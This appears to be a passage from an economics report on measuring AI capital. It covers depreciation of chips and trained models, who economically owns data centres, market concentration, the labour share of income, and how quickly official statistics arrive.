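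The price of AI might be a signal too, but researchers disagree about how to read it. Bontadini and colleagues treat a rapid fall as a leading indicator that AI will spread, because it gives other industries a growing incentive to use AI instead of labour. Korinek and McKelvey expect the fall to slow or even reverse once AI can do most human work, because buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. A slower fall could also mean chips are scarce or technical progress has weakened. If prices levelled off while computing capacity and spending were still growing quickly, a plausible explanation would be strong demand for AI to replace labour, whereas a chip shortage would be more likely if capacity had stalled.

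## Estimating the stock after wear and obsolescence

Even when statisticians have corrected investment for price changes, adding up several years of it overstates how much AI capital a country has, because chips and models lose value quickly. Statistical offices rarely count the assets that remain. They estimate them with the perpetual inventory method:

next year's stock = (1 − *d*) × this year's stock + this year's investment,

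where *d* is depreciation, the share of its value that the stock loses in a year. If investment has long grown at a steady rate *g*, the stock grows at the same rate, and the equation simplifies to

stock = investment ÷ (*g* + *d*).

### How much the depreciation rate matters

| Growth in investment (*g*) | Depreciation (*d*) | Stock, in years of current investment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.83 |
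| 100% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.2 |

When investment doubles every year, raising the depreciation rate from 20 to 40 percent lowers the estimated stock by only 14 percent, because 60 to 70 percent of the year-end stock was bought that year. When investment grows by 5 percent a year, the same change lowers the estimate by 44 percent.

The depreciation rate matters most when investment stops. After three years without new purchases, 51 percent of the stock remains at an annual depreciation rate of 20 percent, but only 22 percent remains at a rate of 40 percent. Without knowing how long chips last, statisticians can estimate AI capital reasonably well during a boom, but they can't estimate how long it would last after a crash.

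*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) includes a stock of AI capital in a model of the world economy and climate that runs to 2100. Over such a long period, the depreciation rate strongly affects the size of the stock. If investment eventually grows by 3 percent a year, annual depreciation of 10 percent gives a stock worth 7.7 years of investment, while 40 percent gives 2.3.

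A single depreciation rate also obscures the difference between a data centre's servers and its building. Suppose $3 million of servers lose 40 percent of their value a year and the $1.5 million building around them loses 3 percent. Together they lose 28 percent in the first year. After five years without replacements they are worth $1.5 million, about 85 percent of which is the building. An account that combined the two would show a third of the capital remaining, even though the servers had lost more than 90 percent of their value.

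### Service lives in official and company accounts

BEA bases depreciation on resale prices where it can. For most other assets it divides a standard factor, which determines how much of the loss comes early, by an assumed service life. For equipment without data the factor is 1.65, so a three-year life gives 1.65 ÷ 3 = 55 percent a year. These rates come from an archived BEA table from about 2012:

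| Asset | Service life, years | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prepackaged software | 3 | 55% |
| Custom and own-account software | 5 | 33% |
| Communications equipment | 11 or 15, by industry | 15% or 11% |
| Electrical transmission equipment | 33 | 5% |
| Office buildings | 36 | 2.5% |

BEA set its service lives for software by judgement in 1999 and was still using them in 2024. The table gives no single depreciation rate for computers because BEA uses profiles of resale prices instead. The profiles for personal computers came from *How fast do personal computers depreciate?*, which found that a used PC loses about half its remaining value each year. AI servers belong to the same broad category of investment, but evidence from office PCs is a weak guide to how fast servers age.

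Cloud companies choose the service lives they use to depreciate their equipment. Cooper (2026) recounts in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that they once commonly wrote off servers over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

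The investor Michael Burry calls the longer equipment lives a form of fraud and estimates that they will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion in 2026–2028. Cooper isn't persuaded, because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably expect to use the same machine for different periods, and a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to record a visible loss. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges when it retired some equipment early.

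This dispute is about reported profits. A company that assumes longer lives for its servers in its accounts doesn't change an official stock that statisticians calculate with their own depreciation rates. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) distinguishes four values for a chip: what it cost less depreciation, what it will earn for its owner, what a buyer would pay, and what equivalent computing would cost today. A three-year-old chip could have a book value of $20,000, earn its owner $30,000 over its remaining life and sell for $12,000, while a new chip that does the same work costs $8,000. Companies report the book value, whereas BEA uses resale prices to estimate what a buyer would pay.

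Physical wear explains little of the loss. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft retired old AI chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, in no case because the chips had stopped working. In one American research cluster, operators replaced 0.36 percent of A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. The seven to nine years overstate how long a typical chip stays in use, because a cloud company may have still been buying a model years after its launch. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues 2026) puts the usual period from delivery to retirement at about three years.

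### What old chips sell and rent for

Cao and colleagues built a working cluster from second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip that they date to 2018, and collected resale prices from eBay. By March 2026, a V100 that had cost $10,000 at launch sold for $60, a fall of 99.4 percent. The A100, launched in 2020 at $12,000, had fallen by 84.2 percent to $1,900. These losses equal steady declines of about 48 percent a year for the V100 and 27 percent for the A100.

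Cao and colleagues paid $215 for each V100 in May 2024, when the model was six years old and had lost 98 percent of its launch price. The A100 still sold for 16 percent of its launch price at almost the same age. Their fitted curves show losses speeding up with age, whereas BEA usually assumes that assets lose a constant percentage of their value each year. However, the resale data begin only three or four years after launch, so the early part of each curve is a guess.

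Resale prices also mix two kinds of loss. *How fast do personal computers depreciate?* separates the loss from ageing from a "revaluation effect", the loss that occurs because new computers of the same quality keep getting cheaper. Suppose a chip loses half its value in a year while the price of equivalent new chips falls by 30 percent. Ageing accounts for a loss of 29 percent, since 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50. If statisticians use a deflator that already includes the 30 percent fall and then depreciate the chip by 50 percent, they count the same obsolescence twice, and a real stock that started at 100 is recorded as 50 instead of 71.

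A shortage can cause older chips to be revalued upward. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the hourly rent of an H100, then four years old, had risen 22 percent in a month to $3.28. Buyers who couldn't get enough of the newest chips had turned to older ones. The H100 was still ageing economically, because it rented for half as much as the newer B200. An account should record the increase as a change in price, because treating it as negative depreciation would make a temporary shortage look like a longer service life. The rent had ranged from roughly $2.50 to more than $3 over the preceding 30 days, so a single month's figure is poor evidence of how long a chip lasts.

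### When a newer model overtakes an old one

A trained model answers questions as well after two years as on the day of its release, so all its depreciation is obsolescence. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured this depreciation in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using weekly data from the marketplace OpenRouter. They followed individual model versions, whose trained weights never change, and calculated each version's share of total revenue.

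A typical frontier model version lost half its share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. Developers stopped serving versions after a median of 16 months, so a typical version is used for more than a year, as the rule for fixed assets requires, but has little value left by then. Using the retirement date to set depreciation would greatly overstate the stock of models.

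The 96 percent is a loss of *share*, and over the same year the marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold. The median frontier version that was still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. Zhang and colleagues calculate that its revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue. For a model that cost $1 billion, the different rates give very different values after one year:

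| Depreciation rate based on | Loss in first year | Value left, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue on the marketplace | 8% | 920 |
| BEA's rate for own-account software | 33% | 670 |
| Revenue, adjusted to large developers' growth | 67–78% | 220–330 |
| Share of marketplace revenue | 96% | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues use the version's share because depreciation compares an old asset with new ones on sale at the same time. A balance sheet also has to include the effect of a growing market, as it would a rise in chip prices. But that effect could disappear quickly. If the market stopped growing, the version's revenue would fall as fast as its share.

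OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these rates may be too high for large companies that have built a model into their systems. The rates also vary by use. A version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and did not decay in translation.

Training also leaves the developer with know-how that it can use in the next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this know-how loses about 39 to 50 percent of its value a year, much less than a version does. No developer discloses how its spending divides between the two, but if half of a $1 billion project went into each, about $270 million to $320 million would remain after a year, compared with $40 million if all of it went into the version.

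### What the stock is worth and what it can do

The value of the stock helps show how wealthy its owners are, but production depends on capital services, the work the stock does in a period. BLS compares these services to hours of labour but notes that statisticians usually can't measure them directly. BLS starts from BEA's investment data and distinguishes depreciation, the loss of value, from deterioration, the loss of services. For example, a chip that runs at full speed for six years and is then scrapped loses about half its value in the first three years, leaving interest aside, but still does as much work in a period as when it was new.

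Assets of equal value can also provide very different amounts of service. Ignoring taxes and price changes, the annual rent that an asset must earn is

rent = value × (required return + depreciation).

With a required return of 10 percent, $1 million of servers that lose 40 percent of their value a year must earn $500,000 a year. A $1 million building that loses 2.5 percent must earn $125,000. BLS weights assets by estimated rents, so a shift from buildings to servers raises measured capital services even if the total value of the stock stays the same.

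Computing is unusual because its services can be measured. Cloud companies sell them by the chip-hour. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI spending, which is based on electricity use and chip rents, is closer to a measure of these services than of the capital stock. Their estimate would fall if owners left their chips idle, but a perpetual inventory estimate of the stock would not.

### Counting computing capacity

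A physical measure avoids many of the problems of valuing old chips, and it can differ widely from a dollar measure. In Cao and colleagues' figures, a thousand used V100s, at $60 each, cost about as much as three used H100s but can produce as many tokens per second as about 59 H100s when running a small language model. The low price may be justified, because V100s use far more electricity per token. A government measuring the country's maximum computing capacity should still count them as 59 H100s, but should use their market value for a balance sheet.

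Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the physical stock of American computing. They divided each year's official investment in computing by the price of a unit of processing speed, then added up the results after depreciation. Almost all the growth came from falling prices, not higher spending. Their method has two weaknesses as a measure of AI capital:

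- If the official depreciation rates include obsolescence, the method removes capacity that still exists. A chip that has lost half its value still runs at full speed.
- They assume that AI uses a constant share of all computing. They doubt this themselves, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US computer investment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

The alternative is to add up chip shipments and subtract retirements. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million chips to data centres in 2023, according to Cao and colleagues. Suppose shipments doubled every year and reached 8 million. The installed stock would then be 14 million chips if each lasted three years, and about 16 million if each lasted eight. As with the dollar stock, the assumed life makes little difference in a boom. Chips differ in speed, so a count is more informative in a common unit, such as Korinek and McKelvey's H100 equivalents.

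Companies increasingly describe their capacity by electricity demand rather than chip count, as in The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026). Gigawatts are easier to check than chip counts because they can be compared with grid connections, but they measure power, not computing. If Meta replaced old chips with more efficient ones, it could do much more computing with the same power.

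### Why net investment can fall during a boom

Net investment is gross investment minus depreciation, and it shows how much the stock is growing. With steady growth,

net investment ÷ gross investment = *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*).

At the depreciation rates in the first table, 71 to 83 percent of investment adds to the stock if investment doubles every year, but only 11 to 20 percent does if it grows 5 percent a year. The rest replaces capital that has worn out or become obsolete.

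Net investment can fall before a boom ends. In this invented example, depreciation is 40 percent, and spending grows for three years, levels off, and stops in year 7. The figures are rounded.

| Year | Gross investment | Depreciation | Net investment | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 260 |
| 3 | 400 | 104 | 296 | 556 |
| 4 | 400 | 222 | 178 | 734 |
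| 5 | 400 | 293 | 107 | 840 |
| 6 | 400 | 336 | 64 | 904 |
| 7 | 0 | 362 | −362 | 542 |

In year 6, companies are spending as much as ever, but 84 percent of that spending only replaces lost value. Gross investment would look like a boom even though the stock had almost stopped growing.

Large technology companies still seem to be in the early part of this pattern. 李 reports in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta is set to reach about $750 billion in 2026, against annual depreciation of about $116 billion. If spending stayed at $750 billion and two-thirds of it went on equipment with a five-year life, depreciation on equipment alone would rise to $500 billion a year within about five years. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that such short reinvestment cycles, together with uncertain demand for AI, could become a risk to the wider economy over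 the medium term.

The mix of assets also affects how much investment adds to the capital stock. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses BEA data to calculate that depreciation in 2024 equalled 24.4 percent of the private stock of intellectual property, 13.7 percent of equipment and 2.8 percent of non-residential structures. If each stock grew by 5 percent a year, about 17 percent of spending on intellectual property would be net investment, compared with 64 percent for structures. Companies that move money from buildings into software and research can therefore raise gross investment while adding less to their capital.

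Trained models depreciate the fastest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that net investment in model versions is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment. Their estimated depreciation rate is equivalent to a model version losing about 55 percent of its value every quarter. Annual accounts would handle such assets badly, because a version released in January would lose nearly all its value by December. Even quarterly accounts would need to depreciate a new version from the week of its release.

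## Finding out who owns AI capital and who receives its income

National accounts give only totals for industries and sectors, so a government worried about concentration has to trace AI capital to the firms that control it, and then trace the income from that capital to people.

AI capital is harder to trace because firms don't always own the computers they use. Carollo and colleagues describe how AI developers build part of their computing capacity and buy or lease the rest, often from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

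### Four companies and one data centre

Because the SNA assigns a leased asset to its economic owner, who may not be its legal owner, the terms of the lease matter. The UN Statistics Division's *Contracts, leases, licenses and permits*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rules, distinguishes two kinds of lease for buildings and equipment:

- Under an operating lease, the legal owner keeps the risks and usually handles repairs. The user pays for a service, and the asset stays on the legal owner's balance sheet.
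- Under a finance lease, the user takes on most of the risks and rewards. Statisticians record the deal as if the legal owner had lent the user the money to buy the asset, so the asset and a matching debt go on the user's balance sheet.

The European Commission's *Contracts, leases and licences* makes the same distinction for EU countries. The kind of lease doesn't depend on its length. A company that leases an airport for only a year at a time is still its economic owner if it takes full responsibility for maintenance and damage.

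Suppose a property developer builds a $10 billion data centre, servers included, and sells it to a financing company that investors have set up for the purpose. The financing company leases it to a cloud provider for $4 billion a year. The cloud provider spends $0.5 billion on electricity and other inputs and sells all the computing to an AI developer for $5 billion.

| Company ($ billion) | Operating lease | Finance lease |
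|---|---|---|
| Property developer | Sells the data centre and owns nothing afterwards | The same |
| Financing company | Owns the data centre; value added of 4 in the leasing industry | Holds a loan of 10; counts as a financial company, with very little value added |
| Cloud provider | Owns no data centre; value added of 0.5 | Owns the data centre and owes 10; value added of about 4.5 in computing services |
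| AI developer | Owns no data centre; buys computing for 5 | The same |

The country has $10 billion of capital and about $4.5 billion of value added under either type of lease. But with an operating lease, an AI account that covered only the computing-services industry would leave out the entire data centre. Rewriting the contract as a finance lease would raise the cloud provider's value added about ninefold without changing anything in the building.

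The AI developer has considerable control that neither column shows. It decides what runs on the chips, and if it has reserved all the capacity for five years, no rival can use them during that time. The cloud provider also has some control, because it may be able to end the contract or give its own models priority. If the cloud provider has guaranteed the financing company's debts, it bears much of the risk. That is a reason to treat it as the economic owner even if the contract is labelled an operating lease, but a statistician would have to see the guarantee to know about it.

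Who owns the financing company also matters. If the cloud provider controls this shell company, statisticians normally count the two as one company when both are in the same country, but treat the shell as a separate company when it is abroad.

Under the SNA, a foreign-owned building is treated as belonging to a "notional" resident company, so it counts towards the capital of the country where it stands. A trained model has no fixed physical location, so its recorded location depends much more on how a company arranges its affairs.

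### How Irish GDP grew by 26 percent

On 12 July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. Its press statement, *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), calls the increase unprecedented among OECD economies and defends the figure as following international rules. Khder et al. found no similar increase in jobs or new physical capital. Multinational companies had moved existing intangible assets to Ireland. According to *eolas Magazine*, an Irish policy publication, about €300 billion in assets, many of them patents and licences, was added to the Irish economy that year.

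An Irish parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2016) explains that moving intellectual property to Ireland reduces the royalties Irish companies pay abroad and so raises GDP. It also mentions aircraft leasing and contract manufacturing, in which companies based in Ireland have goods made abroad that count in Irish trade.

Trained models could have the same effect. Suppose an American company owns a model worth $5 billion, and its Irish affiliate earns $4 billion a year by selling access to it in Europe. At first the affiliate pays the whole $4 billion to its parent in royalties, which statisticians subtract from Irish GDP as an import. Then the company transfers the model to the affiliate and the royalties stop. Although no servers or engineers have moved, Irish GDP rises by $4 billion, American GDP falls by the same amount, and $5 billion of AI capital appears to move from the United States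 to Ireland.

Gross national income corrects only part of this. It leaves out the affiliate's profit, which belongs to its American parent, but only the profit that remains after depreciation. If the model loses $3 billion of its value in the year, the profit after depreciation is $1 billion. Statisticians subtract only that $1 billion when they calculate Irish gross national income, so the other $3 billion is still counted. Ireland's statistics office has since introduced a modified measure that also removes depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft.

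Economists disagree about how much the rules are to blame. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) notes that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the assets and used them in production. Connolly (2017), of the Irish statistics office, describes unintended consequences of the 2008 rules that made research and development an asset. Khder et al. want statisticians to clarify who economically owns intellectual property within a multinational. Economic ownership is hard to establish, as the IMF's *Economic Ownership of Intellectual Property Products* (2021) acknowledges, because the buyer and seller belong to the same group and a transfer between them needn't change who makes the decisions.

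For a warning about concentration between countries, it would be safer to count servers by where they are located and models by where the parent company has its headquarters. Otherwise, one company's tax decision could look like a movement of AI capital from one country to another.

### Concentration by owner and by user

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of capacity held by the largest one, three or four firms. The Herfindahl index uses every firm's share:

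Herfindahl index = sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index runs from nearly 0, for very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index exceeds 1,800.

Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight, so the index picks up changes that a top-firm share can miss. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the two largest merge, the index rises from 3,000 to 5,400, while the share of the top three rises only from 90 to 100 percent.

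Suppose a country has ten data centres of the same size, each held by a different financing company. Four cloud providers lease them, and three AI developers use all the capacity.

| Who counts as holding the capacity | Shares, % | Largest firm, % | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owners | Ten with 10 each | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cloud providers | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
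| AI developers using it | 70, 20, 10 | 70 | 5,400 | 1.9 |

The market looks competitive when the machines are grouped by legal owner, but close to a duopoly when the same machines are grouped by user. Even the first row may be misleading, because one investment fund could control several of the financing companies. If it controlled six of them, the index by ultimate owner would be 4,000.

The index can also be lower for users than for cloud providers. If the providers rented their capacity by the hour to a thousand businesses of equal size, the index by user would be 10, but those businesses would still depend on four suppliers, any of which could raise prices or refuse service. A government therefore needs both indexes. It should measure shares in computing capacity, because an old chip's price can be a poor guide to the work it does.

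### Why the largest firms disappear from official tables

Statistical offices already collect much of the information needed for such an index, but they promise companies confidentiality, which limits what they can publish about an industry with few firms.

Suppose three firms spend 60, 35 and 5 on AI servers. If the statistical office publishes the total of 100, the second firm can subtract its own 35 and learn that the largest spent at most 65, a limit only about 8 percent above the true figure. Under a common rule, the office withholds a total if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's spending to within a set margin, say 10 percent, so it would withhold this one. If the firms had spent 50, 30 and 20 a year earlier, the second firm's upper limit for the largest would have been 70, which is 40 percent too high, so the office could have published that year's total.

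The total disappears because the third firm has shrunk. In other words, the data go missing when the industry becomes more concentrated.

When the office withholds this industry's figure, it must also withhold at least one other, perhaps for an industry that has nothing to do with AI. Otherwise, anyone could find the missing number by subtracting the published figures from the total for all industries. A blank cell is therefore an unreliable warning, because readers can't tell whether the office left it blank to protect that figure or a different one.

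Publishing only the index can still reveal each firm's share. If an industry has two firms and the index is 5,800, their shares must be 70 and 30 percent. The office could publish the index in wide bands, ask the companies for permission, or combine the industry with a larger one, which would hide the AI firms among others. BEA runs a programme that lets specially sworn researchers work with company-level data, though they can't publish anything that would identify a company.

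The Irish case shows how confidentiality can keep the public from learning which companies drive a change in official statistics. A handful of multinationals may have changed the recorded size of the economy by a quarter in the 2015 figures, but the statistics office refused to name them, according to eolas Magazine.

### What company reports show

Listed companies publish their accounts, so researchers can identify the largest investors without waiting for a statistical office. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were set to spend about $750 billion on capital in 2026, equivalent to about 2.2 percent of US GDP. If 70 percent of that spending is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, the domestic part is about 1.6 percent of GDP. Both figures include some spending unrelated to AI.

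In a San Francisco Federal Reserve letter, *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) looked at which firms account for the growth in investment. They searched the transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investors for sentences about AI, subtracted the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive ones, and divided the result by the length of the call. A firm counted as "AI positive" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost a quarter of US listed firms qualified by the third quarter of 2025, up from nearly none in 2016.

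Those firms accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending from the beginning of 2024, while spending by the rest fell slightly. In 2025, AI-positive firms contributed 11 percentage points of growth, of which 10 came from the largest firms, those in the top 1 percent of all firms by assets. For research and development, the largest firms contributed 7 of 8 points. Most of the largest firms' contribution to capital spending came from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta.

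This is strong evidence that a few firms are driving the *growth* of investment, but it doesn't show what share of AI capital they hold. For example, if the largest firms raise their spending from 40 to 50 while everyone else goes from 60 to 61, the largest account for 10 of the 11 points of growth but only 45 percent of total spending.

The method covers only listed firms, which make about 60 percent of American business investment outside housing, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held in 2025. It also relies on what managers talk about to classify firms, and it counts all of a firm's investment once the firm qualifies.

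Kalyani and Li warn that a small group of large firms will bear most of the cost if demand for AI disappoints. They add that if demand holds up, smaller firms that rely on the large firms' infrastructure may face higher prices, which could slow the spread of AI.

### The labour share in 2026

National accounts show how much income goes to workers as a group. The broadest measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up incomes. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 was on course to be the first year below 50 percent since 1929.

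The annual series in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, puts that in context:

| Year | Employee compensation, % of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5 |
| 1970 (highest) | 58.4 |
| 2000 | 56.6 |
| 2014 | 52.2 |
| 2022 | 51.7 |
| 2024 | 51.9 |

Most of the decline in the labour share since 1970 happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the share was slightly higher two years later. The drop of more than two points since 2024 fits the timing of the AI boom better, but it is recent and statisticians may still revise it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, points out that the share had already dropped in the 2000s and fell sharply again after the pandemic.

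Profits have been rising. The World Socialist Web Site's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026) cites a calculation by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that profits reached 12.1 percent of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026. According to BEA, they grew by a further $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates.

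A second official measure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of their output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau had first published an even lower figure for the second quarter, 52.8 percent, but its annual revision in September raised that, to about 53.4 percent judging from its indexes of labour costs and prices. An alarm set at 53 percent would have gone off on the original second-quarter figure, even though the revised share was above that level.

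### What can move the share besides automation

Some non-labour income has little to do with AI or companies. For example, gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their homes. *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, calculates that rental income rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this problem by excluding owner-occupied housing, along with government and nonprofit institutions.

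Depreciation is a larger concern for AI because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a country's gross income is 100, of which 50 is wages and 20 is depreciation. It then buys many short-lived servers, which raise both gross income and depreciation by 10. Labour's share of gross income falls from 50 to 45 percent. Its share of net income, after depreciation, stays at 62.5 percent, because the owners spend the extra 10 on replacing servers. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* used a similar adjustment, together with one for self-employment, to argue that the long decline in labour's share was an illusion. Its data are too old to show what is happening now, but an early-warning system should track both the gross and net shares.

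The income of the self-employed is hard to classify because it combines pay for their work with a return on their capital. Gross domestic income counts only employees' pay as labour income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that an hour of self-employed work earns the same pay as an hour of employee work in the same sector. If employees in both their sectors earn $45 an hour, a consultant who makes $150,000 in 2,000 hours has $90,000 of labour income and $60,000 of capital income. A shopkeeper who works the same hours and makes $30,000 also has $90,000 of labour income, and therefore capital income of −$60,000.

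Owners who work in their own companies can also choose whether to take their earnings as wages or profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post on the blog econjared, reports research by the economists Zidar and Zwick on American owners who chose profit because tax rules favoured it. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the labour share to this relabelling, mostly in professional services, finance and health care.

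Stock pay, by contrast, can raise the measured labour share for a while during a stock market boom. American statisticians count most of it as wages when employees receive their shares or exercise their options. If an AI company promises an engineer shares worth $200,000 and they are worth $1 million when she receives them, her recorded pay includes the full $1 million.

The capital share also includes monopoly profit, which matters most for telling market concentration apart from automation. Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year on $10 billion of servers that lose 40 percent of their value a year. The servers must earn $5 billion a year to cover both. If the owner has few competitors and earns $8 billion, statisticians record all of it as capital income, although $3 billion comes from market power rather than extra machines. In principle, a government could estimate monopoly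 profit by subtracting the required earnings from the actual ones. But if the servers really lose 60 percent of their value a year, they must earn $7 billion, and the monopoly profit is only $1 billion. Uncertainty about how fast servers lose value makes it harder to tell whether AI companies are overcharging.

### From profits to people

The distribution of capital income affects public finances as well as inequality. Fortune (2026) warns that if more and more output goes to the owners of data centres and their shareholders, the tax base may grow much more slowly than the economy. Distributional accounts, which divide national totals among households, are the obvious source to check for such a shift.

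The United States has two official sets of statistics on how income and wealth are distributed among households. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the distribution of personal income annually, with a lag of about a year. The Federal Reserve publishes the distribution of household wealth quarterly, about three months after each quarter ends, with separate figures for groups as small as the richest 0.1 percent. Neither set shows how much of a household's income or wealth comes from AI.

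BEA's measure of personal income leaves out much of what AI companies earn for their owners, because it includes dividends but not the profits a company keeps. If a company makes $50 billion in profit, pays $5 billion in dividends and spends the rest on servers, only the $5 billion counts as personal income. The other $45 billion may well raise the share price, but that is a capital gain, which BEA also excludes. In a takeoff, companies would have strong reasons to reinvest their profits, so the measure could leave out the most income when owners were gaining fastest.

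Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have built distributional accounts that assign retained profits to shareholders. Their results depend heavily on how they allocate income that doesn't appear on tax returns. Gerald Auten and David Splinter made different assumptions and found a much smaller long-run rise in the top 1 percent's share of income.

The Federal Reserve's wealth accounts reflect capital gains on listed shares because they use market prices. But their data on who owns what come mainly from a household survey conducted every three years, so changes in the distribution of wealth are hard to see between surveys. Suppose two households each own $100,000 of shares. One holds AI companies, whose shares double, and the other holds companies whose shares don't move. Spreading the total gain evenly would give each household $150,000, when one has $200,000 and the other $100,000.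 Shares in private AI companies are even harder to track, because they have no daily market price.

Neither set of accounts records voting control. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and her shares carry ten votes each while the others carry one. She has 100 of the 190 votes and can outvote everyone else, but even a perfect account of wealth would show her owning only a tenth of the company. Savers who own shares through an investment fund receive the gains, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. American listed companies must disclose their largest holders' voting power, so a government could add it to an ownership account for those companies. Private AI developers have no such general duty, so a government would have to require them to report it.

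## Getting the figures in time

American statisticians publish investment figures within about a month. Figures on the capital stock, industry productivity and the distribution of income take about nine months to more than a year, which is a long delay when spending on computers is growing by more than 50% a year.

### The publication calendar

According to BEA, investment in computers and related equipment rose 60 percent in a year, from an annual rate of $254 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The last column of the table shows how much this spending would grow before each figure came out if it kept rising 60 percent a year. That growth is measured from the middle of the period for figures on spending and income, and from the end of the period for figures on stocks and wealth.

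| Series | Frequency | Delay after the period ends | Rise in spending before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Monthly | 31–33 days | 6% |
| GDP and investment, first estimate | Quarterly | 29–30 days | 10% |
| GDP and investment, second estimate | Quarterly | 56 days | 14% |
| Distribution of household wealth | Quarterly | About 3 months | 12% |
| Capital stocks | Annual | About 9 months | 42% |
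| Distribution of personal income | Annual | About a year | 100% |
| Industry productivity accounts | Annual | More than a year | More than 100% |

A month's delay in the investment figures matters little if a government needs two years to introduce a new tax. The delay for capital stocks is more serious, but statisticians could avoid most of it by applying the perpetual inventory method every quarter. They could publish their estimate of the end-of-March stock in late April, as soon as they had the quarter's investment figure.

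Statistics on the distribution of income are harder to speed up, because much of the evidence comes from tax returns that people file the following year. Industry productivity accounts are also slow, because they need detailed annual data on what each industry buys. Those are the accounts that would show productivity accelerating outside the technology industries, so official confirmation of a takeoff could come long after it happened.

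### How growth of 3.4 percent became 4.3 percent

The first estimate of GDP growth is often wrong. On 29 October, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later the bureau raised the figure to 4.3 percent. The revision of 0.9 percentage points was larger than most estimates of AI's contribution to growth, net of imports, in any quarter of 2025 or 2026.

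Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, driven by the AI build-out and software. BEA raised its estimate of nominal GDP growth by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so about a third of the revision came from lower estimates of inflation. It cut growth in its price index for everything Americans buy from 3.0 to 2.7 percent but left growth in the index for consumer purchases at 2.1 percent. The change must therefore have come from the prices of investment goods or government purchases. Lower price estimates can raise measured real investment even if BEA has found no additional spending.

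BEA has to assume some of the data behind its first estimate of GDP. The Census Bureau, which surveys construction, published its September figures on 2 November, four days after BEA's estimate. *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026) reports that data-centre construction rose 8.6 percent that month. That rise added less than $3 billion to the quarter's annual rate of spending, while the whole revision to GDP was about $75 billion. The missing month of data-centre construction therefore explains very little of the revision.

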